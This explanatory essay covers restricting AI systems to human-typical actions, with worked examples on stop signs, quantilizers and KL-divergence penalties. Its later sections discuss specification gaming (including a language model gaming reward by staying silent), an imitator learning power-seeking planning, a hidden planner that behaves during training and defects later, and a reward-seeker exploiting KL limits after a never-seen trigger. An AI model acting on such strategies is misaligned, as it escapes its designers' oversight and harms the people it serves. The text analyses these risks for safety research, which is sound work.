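# When restricting AI to human-typical actions makes outcomes less safe

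## What it means to restrict an AI to human-typical actions

Some AI systems choose actions, such as steering a car, recommending a treatment or responding to an alert on a computer network. One way to make such a system safer is to keep its actions close to what people doing the same job would do. An action is *human-typical* if those people take it with appreciable probability in the same situation. A *human-likeness constraint* is any rule or penalty that keeps the system's choices close to the distribution of human actions. These constraints are appealing because people mostly avoid disaster in their jobs, but people also make mistakes, and a system that stays close to human behavior can make the same ones.

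Stop signs are a simple example. In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, broadcast a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said the software had no line of code for slowing at speed bumps, leaving room for cyclists or halting at stop signs. It had learned to drive from videos of Teslas on the road. It handled a roundabout well, waiting for two cars to pass, but at one stop sign it only slowed down, then rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, was in the car and said that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, wrote in a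 2022 recall notice for an earlier Tesla feature that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash.

Imitation was working as intended at that stop sign, because if nearly all drivers roll through, software that copies them faithfully will too. On the same drive, the car almost ran a red light and Musk had to intervene. That seems to be a different kind of fault. Few drivers run red lights, so the software was probably failing to copy people there.

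### Ways of imposing the constraint

Every version of the constraint holds the AI close to a *base policy*, a distribution of actions recorded from people or modelled on them. In this field, a policy maps a situation to an action, or to the odds of several actions. For a car nearing a stop sign, the base policy might give high odds to a slow roll, low odds to a full stop and tiny odds to driving through at speed.

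The simplest way to use a base policy is to copy it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as a process in which an agent acquires a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. The data typically pair each situation with the action that someone took in it. Training adjusts a model until it predicts those actions well, and the finished model, an *imitator*, then acts as it predicts a person would. In practice, the expert is whoever supplied the recordings, and that person may have acted poorly, as a driver in a hurry might. Basic imitation does not train the imitator to do better than the expert. The paper states that outperforming the expert is not generally the aim, although some newer methods attempt it.

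A designer who does want something better can add a score. The system learns by trial and error which actions raise the score (reinforcement learning), and the designer subtracts a penalty that grows as the system's choices move away from the base policy. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Chatbots are the most familiar case. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), the leading language models of the time started from a model that only predicted text, and developers then trained them for reward while penalising departures from that predictor.

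Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the same idea to simulated cars. They rewarded a car only for reaching its destination. They deliberately left out safe distances and the rules of the road so that the cars would learn these from the human data through the penalty. If the penalty is set to zero, the human data have no effect, and if it is set very high, the system more or less goes back to copying.

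The *quantilizer* also combines copying with scoring. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). As Carey (2019) explains in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, it ranks human demonstrations by score, then picks at random from the top tenth, or whatever fraction the designer chooses. The chosen action is therefore always one that a person took. Suppose the data hold a thousand approaches to one stop sign. If the score measures time saved, the top hundred are those in which the driver barely braked. If it measures how nearly the car came to rest, the top hundred are about five full stops (taking Elluswamy's figure at face value) and ninety-five near stops.

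The strictest option is to forbid actions outside the human range altogether. A penalty only discourages rare actions, and a high enough score can outweigh it. Carey worries that weighing the score against the penalty may lead the AI to an action nobody demonstrated, in which case the human data put no limit on how bad the action's unscored effects could be.

A ban avoids that if someone can find the edge of the human range, which is hard. An imitator only approximates the people it imitates, and in an unfamiliar situation it assigns some probability to actions they would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", with the imitator asking for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. The ideal version requires too much computation to run, so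 for now the proposal is only theoretical. Even a perfect ban would still allow the rolling stop, which is in the middle of the human range.

### Typical, best, approved and beneficial

People who argue for human-like AI can mean at least four things, and it's easy to switch between them without noticing.

Elluswamy's remark was about what people *typically* do. A plain imitator meets that standard when it works, and most of the methods above start from it.

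Companies more often advertise the standard of what the *best* people do. The Truth About Cars' *Wayve System Aims To Mimic Humans As Industry Finds New AI Uses* has a description of the driving software made by the company Wayve as "basically trained to mimic" human drivers, with fine-tuning afterwards towards expert-like performance. Tesla has made a similar claim to European regulators. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence supporting its request for exemptions from driver-assistance rules, the company writes that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Yet one of the exemptions would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, in order to suit the surrounding traffic. The description appeals to the best drivers and the exemption to ordinary ones. Tesla may well be right that keeping pace with traffic is safer than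 obstructing it. But that is a claim about crashes, and the evidence Tesla offers for this particular exemption compares the car's speed with the speed of the vehicles around it. (Its collision figures cover the system as a whole.)

Someone also has to pick out "the best people". *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), a paper on robot imitation, lists techniques for learning from demonstrations of mixed quality, including estimating how reliable each demonstration is, ranking demonstrations and using feedback about which behaviour people prefer. All of these need some signal of quality beyond the record of what people did. So a designer who switches from typical people to the best people is relying on a score again, along with any mistakes in it.

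What people would *approve of* is different again. Most drivers who roll through stop signs would presumably tell a learner to stop. The regulators who insisted on full stops were applying a standard of approval, which conflicted with the typical behaviour in Tesla's data. Approval is also an imperfect standard because people can only judge what they see and understand, so a safe action might look reckless to a supervisor and a harmful one might look careful.

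The remaining standard is whether an action leads to *good outcomes*, which in driving means fewer people hurt. People ultimately care about this standard most, but it is often the hardest to apply when choosing what to do, because rolling through one stop sign almost never hurts anyone. The harm only becomes apparent when drivers do it a great many times.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes a thought experiment in which these standards conflict. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it takes ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the person does. On many natural measures of resemblance, the robot would resemble the person most closely by failing every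 time, since a collapsed pile is the one human result it can reproduce. A slow, successful stack is what anyone would want from the robot, and it meets the standards of approval and outcome, but it fails the standard of typicality because it never occurs in the human data.

As a way out, Christiano suggests going back to maximising something. The robot could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour, or designers could focus on outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the second approach. It infers the goal behind an expert's behaviour and trains the system to pursue it, possibly by other means. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it as concerned with "why" the expert acts in a certain way, while ordinary imitation is concerned with "how". Christiano's essay treats the return to maximising as sensible but carrying some danger, and people wanted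 imitation in order to avoid that danger.

### Why designers want the constraint

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the AI a *proxy objective*, a measurable score to optimise in place of their real aim. *Specification gaming* is scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. One of Carey's examples is a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It maximised its score by circling endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. In other experiments, researchers evolved simulated creatures for walking speed, and the creatures grew large legs and fell over, since falling is fast. Nothing was at stake in these cases, but MIRI's announcement describes a hypothetical system that is given the task of making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

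Human behaviour shows much of what the score leaves out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the example of gripping a wet cup, where anyone can demonstrate the right force though hardly anyone could state it. In Carey's account, a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions so long as the demonstrations properly show it. A trader's records contain no rule against crashing the market, but a system that keeps to ordinary trades is much less likely to crash it.

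The argument also rests on people's track record. Cohen and colleagues assume that the people an AI copies avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, but not that they are trustworthy in every respect. For example, a driver who rolls through stop signs still doesn't drive on the pavement to save a minute. Christiano gives the strongest form of the appeal, which is that an agent that simply predicts its user and does the same "never does anything you wouldn't do". You could be confident that it would not plan to take over the world, unless you would. He then argues that real imitators can't guarantee this, because they cannot match people exactly and what they do instead depends on how they approximate human behaviour.

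Whether an action is safe also depends partly on whether the people nearby expect it. A supervisor who has watched thousands of people do a job can tell when something is going wrong, but loses much of that ability when the system's actions look like nothing a person would do. Drivers rely on the same familiarity with how people act. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that simulated cars that learn only by driving among copies of themselves have no built-in reason to prefer one side of the road. They may also drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. A city full of such cars might work quite well, but one of them in ordinary traffic would be dangerous because other drivers wouldn't expect its actions.

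### Two kinds of harm

Restricting an AI to human-typical actions also has drawbacks. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that flawed experts can bring bias or errors into the data, which the learner then reproduces, particularly in unusual situations. Human habits are also suited to human bodies. A driver at a crossing has to look left and then right, while a Tesla has eight cameras covering every direction at once, so the way people drive doesn't settle what is safest for the car. Perhaps the car can roll through an empty crossing at less risk than a person can. Or perhaps it could avoid some collisions that a human driver couldn't, using manoeuvres no person would attempt, and the constraint prevents it from doing so.

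There are two harms to weigh. One is the *everyday harm* of inherited human error, such as the rolled stop sign repeated by every car that runs the software. Each instance is nearly always harmless, but occasionally one kills someone. The other is the *rare severe harm* of specification gaming, where a system finds a high-scoring strategy that no person would have used and whose damage no one had bounded in advance. The two categories overlap, since plenty of specification gaming is trivial, as in the boat example, and a single inherited error can be fatal. Everyday harm leaves a record, so someone can count it given enough miles. Severe gaming may leave no record until the first disaster, so estimates of its likelihood lean heavily on theory and on analogies with small cases. This difference makes it tempting to decide based only on the harm that can be counted, or to let the one that can't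 be counted override everything else.

Tightening the constraint generally increases everyday harm and reduces the risk of severe harm, and loosening it does the reverse. Designers can sometimes avoid this tradeoff by correcting a specific human habit. When Tesla trained its software to obey stop signs, it overrode drivers' habit of disobeying them and could leave the rest of the car's driving tied to the human data. This was possible because the habit was already notorious and everyone knew what the safer action was. A designer can't make such a correction as easily when people's errors are less well known, or when nobody has tried the safer action often enough to be sure it is safer.

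## Which human errors a restriction keeps and which it removes

Software that copies drivers faithfully will roll through stop signs but mostly stop at red lights, because people stop more reliably at red lights. Human-likeness constraints are very sensitive to how often people already take the safer action, but not to how dangerous the error is.

An *occasional error* is an unsafe action that people sometimes take although they usually take a safer one, like running a red light. A *habitual error* is an unsafe action that most people take, so the safer one is rare or missing in the human data. To compare the constraints, suppose drivers run a certain red light with probability 0.02 and come to a full stop at a certain stop sign with probability 0.001 (a fifth of the rate Elluswamy gave). Suppose also that drivers have only two options at each place, one safe and one unsafe.

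### Copying and majority votes

A perfect imitator chooses each action as often as people do, so it will run the red light 2 percent of the time and make one full stop in a thousand approaches. *Transcendence* (2024) proves more generally that if a model reproduces an equal mixture of several experts, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them.

Designers can, though, shift a model's probabilities towards actions that are already likely by lowering a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of one half, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of running the red light falls from 0.02 to about 0.0004, and the probability of a full stop at the sign falls from 0.001 to about 0.000001. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most common action, so it never runs the light or comes to a full stop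 at the sign.

*Transcendence* likens low temperature to a majority vote among the experts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured how accurate such a vote can be. They invented a large set of facts about fictional entities, gave each simulated expert a copy with some of the facts corrupted at random, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on what the experts wrote. Even when each expert had 20 percent of the facts right, a model trained on the writing of a hundred experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature one it did about as well as a single expert.

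This worked because the experts made different mistakes. No single wrong answer was as common as the correct one, which had only a 20 percent share. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions. Drivers at the stop sign all make the same mistake, so recording another million of them would only increase the imitator's confidence in that mistake.

### The quantilizer's cap

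The base policy takes action a with probability D(a). In Carey's formal definition, a *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions by score and selects from the top down until it has covered a share q of the base policy's probability. It multiplies D(a) by 1/q for each selected action, reduces the last action's probability so that the total is 1, and gives all lower-ranked actions a probability of zero. With q = 1, it copies the base policy. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

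It follows that no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The same cap underlies the quantilizer's guarantee that expected harm rises at most 1/q-fold, which MIRI summarises.

With q = 0.1, an action's probability can rise at most tenfold. Even if the score ranks the full stop first, its probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.01, so the car still rolls through 99 times in 100. At the red light, if the score ranks stopping above running the light, the top tenth contains only stops and the probability of running it falls to 0. If the score measures time saved, running the light ranks first and its probability rises to 0.2, ten times the human rate.

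A designer could fix the stop-sign case by lowering q to about 0.001, which lets the probability of a full stop reach 0.99. But then any other action that people take once in a thousand times can also become nearly certain if it scores highly. Running the red light could already become certain at q = 0.02.

Rare actions also take a lot of computing to find. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes a natural way to build a quantilizer by drawing many samples from an imitator and keeping the one that scores best. Ten samples contain a full stop about 1 percent of the time, in line with the cap. The designer needs about 4,600 samples for a 99 percent chance of finding one. The post concludes that this gives little improvement for the computing involved. It also warns that the imitator's rarest outputs are the most likely to no longer be human-like.

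### KL divergence with the AI first

The quantilizer limits the biggest increase in any one action's probability. KL divergence takes an average over all the actions instead. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

where the sum runs over the actions and the natural logarithm gives an answer in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Since P supplies the weights in the average, swapping P and Q changes the answer, sometimes enormously.

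The usual penalty is the divergence KL(AI‖human). Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the average amount of evidence you would get that the AI was in control if you watched it act without knowing whether it was the AI or a person.

A car that never runs the red light gives itself away very little, because people stop there 98 percent of the time. Removing the error entirely costs ln(1/0.98), or 0.020 nats. A full stop at the stop sign is much more revealing. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.99 costs

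0.99 × ln(0.99/0.001) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.999) ≈ 6.8 nats,

more than 300 times as much. Nothing in either sum refers to safety. If rolling through that stop sign killed someone every week, the correction would still cost 6.8 nats.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a penalty of β times this divergence. It gives each action a probability proportional to

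human(a) × exp( R(a) / β )

where R(a) is the action's score. What matters for the odds between two actions is therefore the gap between their scores. Suppose the safe action leads by 4.6β at both places, which multiplies its odds by about 100. Running the red light drops to 0.0002, but the full stop only climbs to 0.09. To reach 0.99 it would need a lead of about 11.5β. And if the score were to favour running the red light by the same 4.6β, the car would run it about two times in three.

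Averaging makes the KL limit looser than the quantilizer in one respect. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 stays within ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of the base policy. Another policy within 2.3 nats makes a full stop 43 percent of the time, compared with the quantilizer's 1 percent.

When actions vary continuously, the same correction produces a larger KL divergence from human behavior if people act more alike. Suppose drivers leave an average gap of one second to the car in front, and a designer wants the AI to leave two. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the AI's gaps vary as much as people's do, the KL divergence is the square of the change in the average gap divided by twice the variance. That is 2 nats if the standard deviation is half a second, and 50 nats if it is a tenth of a second.

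*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) took a model of a demonstrator who reached 60 percent of the best possible performance and varied only the spread of its actions. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL terms grew very large, training became unstable and the learner's results got worse. The penalty for departing from uniform behaviour is equally severe whether people act alike because there is one right way to do something or because they share a bad habit.

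### KL divergence with people first

KL(human‖AI) reverses the thought experiment, so you watch a person and collect evidence that the AI is not in control. If the AI never runs red lights, seeing the person run one is conclusive, so the penalty for removing the error entirely is infinite. *TMPO* (2026) states the general rule that the penalty grows without limit as the learner's probability of anything the reference policy does approaches zero.

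Making the error rarer is cheap, however. Cutting it from 0.02 to 0.0002 costs

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0002) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.9998) ≈ 0.07 nats.

Each further tenfold cut in the error's probability adds less than 0.05 nats. A limit of one nat would in principle let the error become rarer than one in 10^23, so the infinite penalty matters less in practice than it seems.

The direction of the KL divergence matters more when a designer uses the divergence as a penalty to weigh against a score. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works out the best policy under a KL(human‖AI) penalty. Each action's probability is proportional to its human probability, divided by an amount that grows as its score falls behind. If stopping at the red light leads by 10β, the probability of the error falls only to about 0.0018. Under KL(AI‖human), the same lead would push it below one in a million. KL(human‖AI)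 preserves human mistakes in the sense that everything people do keeps some of the AI's probability, and the formula has no term for whether they were right to do it.

Plain imitation works in this direction as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows that supervised copying minimises the divergence with the data first, while training for reward with the usual penalty minimises it with the model first. An imitator that left out the 2 percent of drivers who run the light would therefore score very badly on the measure used to train it.

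Habitual errors are a surprise here, because KL(human‖AI) is the more lenient direction for correcting them:

| Change to the human behaviour | KL(AI‖human), nats | KL(human‖AI), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Run the red light with probability 0.0002 instead of 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.07 |
| Never run it | 0.020 | infinite |
| Make a full stop with probability 0.5 instead of 0.001 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Make a full stop with probability 0.99 instead of 0.001 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
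| Make a full stop with probability 0.99 where people never do | infinite | 4.6 |

In KL(people‖AI), an action people never take adds nothing to the sum directly. The AI is penalised only for the probability it takes away from what people do. This leniency helps the full stop, but it applies equally to any bizarre action that no driver has ever tried. Cohen and colleagues favour KL(AI‖base) for safety because an outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible as long as the divergence is finite.

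Since the two directions measure different things, an AI can be close to people on one and far from them on the other. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both while training language models with the usual penalty. Strengthening the penalty shrank KL(AI‖reference) quickly and KL(reference‖AI) much more slowly, because the models were still dropping things the reference policy did. Such a gap could mean that a system has stopped making human errors or that it has stopped using good alternatives, and the figures alone don't show which.

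Whether the dropped behaviour is worth keeping seems to vary with the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with KL(AI‖reference), and suggests that the other direction kept the model's choices more varied than was useful. For chess, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) favoured the other direction in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They fine-tuned a network that had learned to imitate a chess engine's search, and found that KL(AI‖reference) concentrated its choices about twice as much and lost the hardest solutions, although the two directions were statistically tied in playing strength.

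The chess experiment also suggests that the formulas overestimate how often a trained system will take good but rare actions. They describe the best policy under each penalty, but a system that learns by trial and error must try an action before it can learn that it is good. In 71 percent of the puzzles the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice, and the gains from training came from near misses like these. Training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. The reference policy in that experiment was an engine's, not a person's, but if a similar threshold holds for driving, a full stop with a probability of 0.001 is about fifty times too rare to be learned.

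*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) has a theoretical result consistent with this. A KL penalty weak enough to permit a large improvement also lets good responses become rarer during training, and the penalty strongly counteracts this decline only once they are exponentially rare.

### Budgets for one action and for a whole task

A task usually involves many actions, and Cohen and colleagues note that the divergence over the whole sequence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Never running the red light adds 0.020 nats of divergence at one junction and about 20 nats over a thousand.

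One designer might allow a car 0.05 nats per action, and another might allow it 10 nats for a day's driving. Under the per-action limit, the car can stop at every red light, but its probability of making a full stop at a stop sign can never exceed about 0.023 because unused nats don't carry over. Under the daily limit, the car can make one nearly certain full stop using 6.8 nats, which leaves enough to correct its behavior at about 160 red lights but not enough for a second such stop that day. If it uses no nats at stop signs, it can correct its behavior at about 500 red lights.

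*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a per-action limit for robots, keeping the robot's policy within a fixed KL divergence of a model of the human operator's policy in every situation. Under the paper's assumptions, this caps how far the robot's average movement can be from the operator's.

A per-action limit also permits strange sequences of ordinary-looking actions. A limit of 0.05 nats per step allows up to 50 nats over a thousand steps. Deviations also compound for quantilizers that choose one step at a time. If each decision is independent, people run three such red lights in a row with probability 0.000008, while a 0.1-quantilizer with a bad score does so with probability 0.008. A tenfold cap on each step therefore allows a thousandfold increase over three steps.

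All this assumes that the base policy gives each full stop the same low probability, regardless of earlier stops. A base policy that conditions on earlier actions can behave quite differently. Suppose that the full stops in the data all come from one driver in a thousand, who always stops. After the car's first full stop, the base policy predicts that it will keep stopping, as that driver does. Always stopping then uses ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats, of the limit in total, however many stops the car makes. If every driver instead stops at random once in a thousand times, a thousand full stops use about 6,900 nats. Correcting a habitual error therefore uses far less of the limit when a few people consistently avoid it, provided that the limit covers the whole task.

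The same mechanism can weaken the restriction on bad behaviour. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the model learned to get empty replies by saying nothing itself. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little more.

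Longer conversations with the same budget didn't weaken the effect. Silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token (roughly, per word) had fallen. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence. A total budget eventually runs out, which is a drawback for someone trying to correct an occasional error at every junction.

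### Bans on actions missing from the data

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, show how a hard ban relates to the other constraints. In their formula the AI's policy is proportional to

exp( score / α ) × human(a)^k

where α sets how strongly the score counts. (They write the power k as a ratio of two other quantities.) A high power gives something close to imitation and a power of one gives the KL penalty. With a power of zero, human frequencies drop out, and all that matters is whether people ever take the action.

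This restriction can leave a lot of room to correct a habitual error. If the full stop is in the human range at all, it has the same starting weight as the rolling stop. A score lead of 4.6α then raises its probability to 0.99, compared with 0.09 under the equivalent KL penalty.

But if the full stop is outside the range, the AI can't choose it, however high it scores. The range has to come from data, and *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that datasets rarely contain actions with very low human probability. A thousand recorded approaches to the stop sign have a 37 percent chance of containing no full stop, while a thousand approaches to the red light will almost certainly include someone running it. A ban on unseen actions may therefore exclude the safe action by chance, but will hardly ever exclude the occasional error.

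An imitator seldom gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so designers may ban every action whose probability falls below a small threshold. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu et al., 2025) defines the human range this way. In the driving example, any threshold between 0.001 and 0.02 forbids the full stop and permits running the red light.

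Mao and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that allows only recorded actions, and they find it too conservative when the best actions are rare in the data. Their alternative also allows actions within a certain distance of recorded ones, and this distance is larger around recorded actions that turned out badly. A car might then brake somewhat harder than any driver on record, perhaps hard enough to stop. This helps when the safer action is a small adjustment to the usual one. The alternative still bans safer actions of a different kind, such as taking a route that avoids the junction, because no recorded action is close enough to them.

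## What the restriction protects against, and where the protection fails

A constraint that makes habitual errors this hard to correct is worth having only if it prevents something worse. Taylor proved a guarantee about how much harm a quantilizer can prevent. In Carey's version, an action's true value is its score plus the value of everything the score leaves out.

The guarantee relies on two assumptions about what the score leaves out. One is that it is never good, so an action may be worse than its score suggests but never better. The other is that people's actions do at most k of unmeasured harm on average. Since a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people, its own average unmeasured harm is at most k/q. Its true value is therefore at least

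expected score − k/q

Suppose a driving score counts punctuality and comfort but leaves out injuries. Then k is the average harm from injuries when people drive, in the same points as the score. Suppose also that copying people scores 10 on average, while the top half of their actions average 12 and the top tenth average 15. The guaranteed true values are:

| Unmeasured harm people do on average (k) | Copy people (q = 1) | Top half (q = 0.5) | Top tenth (q = 0.1) |
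|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 11.8 | 14 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | −25 |

With these scores, the top tenth has the best guarantee when k is below 0.375, the top half when k is between 0.375 and 2, and plain copying when k is above 2.

In the last row, the worst-case rule favours copying people exactly, even though they do a great deal of harm that the score misses. This is surprising, because that harm might seem like a reason to act less like them.

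This happens because the designer doesn't know which actions cause the harm, and the rule is based on the worst case. With k = 4, all the harm might come from the top-scoring tenth of actions, at 40 points each. A quantilizer that picks only from that tenth would then have a true value of 15 − 40 = −25. If all the harm came from low-scoring actions instead, the same quantilizer would avoid it and have a true value of 15. Copying people gives 6 in both cases. The case for copying therefore depends on not knowing where the harm is, which matters more when there is more harm.

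Measuring the harm lowers the average score the top tenth needs for a better guarantee than copying. Suppose researchers find that rolling through stop signs accounts for 3.9 of the 4 points, and the designer subtracts that harm from the score. Copying people now scores 6.1 and still has a guarantee of 6, since people drive as they did before. But k has fallen to 0.1, so the top tenth needs to average more than 7 on the new score to have a better guarantee than copying, rather than more than 46 on the old one. The new score also ranks full stops above rolling ones, although the quantilizer's cap still limits how often the car can make full stops.

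However, k includes rare disasters. An action that people take one time in a million, and that does a million points of harm, adds 1 to k, which is enough to make the top tenth the worst choice in the table instead of the best. A designer with a hundred thousand records would probably have no example of such an action.

### Other assumptions, and three games

Carey worked out that if the score can also miss up to c of good done by an action, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c × (1/q − 1). With c = 1 and k = 1, the top tenth's guarantee drops from 5 to −4. This happens because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms. The average hidden effect of people's actions may look mild only because many small benefits offset a few terrible outcomes, and the quantilizer might pick the actions that lead to the terrible ones.

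Carey shows that when unmeasured harm has a limit but unmeasured good has none, quantilizing never has the best guarantee, and the designer should either copy people or take the highest-scoring action. Suppose the highest score is 16, no action does more than 5 of unmeasured harm, and k = 1. Taking the top action then guarantees 11, copying guarantees 9, and choosing from the top half guarantees 7.

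If there is no limit in either direction, only an exact copy of human behaviour has any guarantee, which strictly excludes every real imitator because all are approximations. Driving seems to fit Taylor's assumptions fairly well, because a driver can do great unrecorded harm at a junction but not much unrecorded good.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately incomplete or misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the aim was to finish quickly, but the score measured how far right the car was. In Hopper, the aim was for a simulated body to stay up and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Video Pinball used the game's own score, and Carey treated the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers as unwanted. The human data came from 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Pinball.

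Systems that learned only to maximise the score gamed it every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when they copied the top 1% of human runs. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Pinball.

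The theory predicts nearly the opposite. Pinball is the one game that meets Taylor's assumptions, because its unmeasured effect can only be bad. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned only from samples of human play and only approximated the intended policy. Small samples would make both problems worse, and the top tenth of the pinball data is just 38 games. In Hopper, the human runs with the most lean were also better overall, so even a poorly chosen score selected good examples to copy.

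### Could an imitator be dangerous by itself?

Plain copying needs the fewest assumptions, but its safety guarantee depends on how accurate the copy is. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be such a poor imitation that it would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target.

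Their point about extinction is stronger than their point about control. Nobody has ever had a realistic chance to control all of humanity, so the historical record is poor evidence of what people would do if they had that chance. Imitators might also end up in situations no person has been in. In the forum thread *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested running very many of them at speeds much faster than human thought.

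Krueger raised a different objection in a 2019 forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a good imitator has to learn something like planning, and it probably won't learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, and the imitator might learn a version of planning without that limit. Such a planner could have reasons to seek power that the person never had. In the later thread, Krueger added that superhuman planning is presumably simpler to describe than human planning, with all its shortcuts and restrictions, and that learning algorithms tend to be biased toward simple explanations.

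Cohen replied that the data would rule out this explanation at once, because a superhuman planner would, for most goals, do things like take over the world, and the people in the data don't. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but still worried about the order in which a neural network learns. It might learn to plan in general before it learned the human limits on planning, and the period in between would be dangerous.

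Cohen and Hutter answer that a training algorithm judges an explanation by how well it fits the data. If a small change would make a nearly correct explanation fit better, an advanced algorithm will probably make the change. This is a good reason to expect a finished imitator to plan like a person, but a weaker answer to the worry about the period before training finishes. That period would matter if the system could affect the world during training or if developers stopped training too early.

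An imitator might also contain a planner with its own goals, which copies people during training so that it can act differently later. Cohen and Hutter reply that training gives such a planner no reason to care about what happens in the world after its current prediction. They also argue that the planner would be redundant, because another part of the network must already predict what a person would do, and the planner would merely pass that prediction along. Training should therefore put the planner's share of the network to better use. They concede that this last argument isn't conclusive.

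Even if they are right, safe imitation might arrive too late to help. Another participant in the thread argued that copying people accurately enough to be safe requires modelling many human quirks that are irrelevant to most tasks. A system that pursues a goal directly can ignore those quirks, so developers might build a dangerous system of that kind before they build a safe imitator.

### Adding a reward to an imitator

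Cohen and Hutter's reassurance applies to systems that only imitate. With Bengio and Russell, they reached a more worrying conclusion about systems that pursue a reward while a KL limit keeps them close to an imitator. In new situations, an imitator can't rule out some inhuman actions, but by itself it would rarely choose them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a system pursuing reward can seek out those actions and make them much more likely.

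Being close to an imitator also doesn't imply being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never drive on the pavement at a certain junction, but the imitator has little data and gives this a probability of 1 percent. Measured in the direction that imitation training minimises, the imitator's divergence from people is only about 0.01 nats. An AI that matches the imitator, driving on the pavement 1 percent of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people, because people never drive there.

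Theorem 1, the paper's main theorem, shows how far this can go for an idealised imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the human data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight.

For every program that predicts the person well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts reward-maximising actions instead. The second program is longer only by the description of the event, the reward and a procedure for finding high-reward actions. The human data provides no evidence against it, because the event hasn't occurred yet. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. An AI can then wait for the event and start maximising reward, and its total divergence from the imitator will be about 14 nats, however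 long it continues.

More data barely helps. Once an event appears in the records, the twins that depend on it are no longer a threat, but there is always another event that hasn't happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

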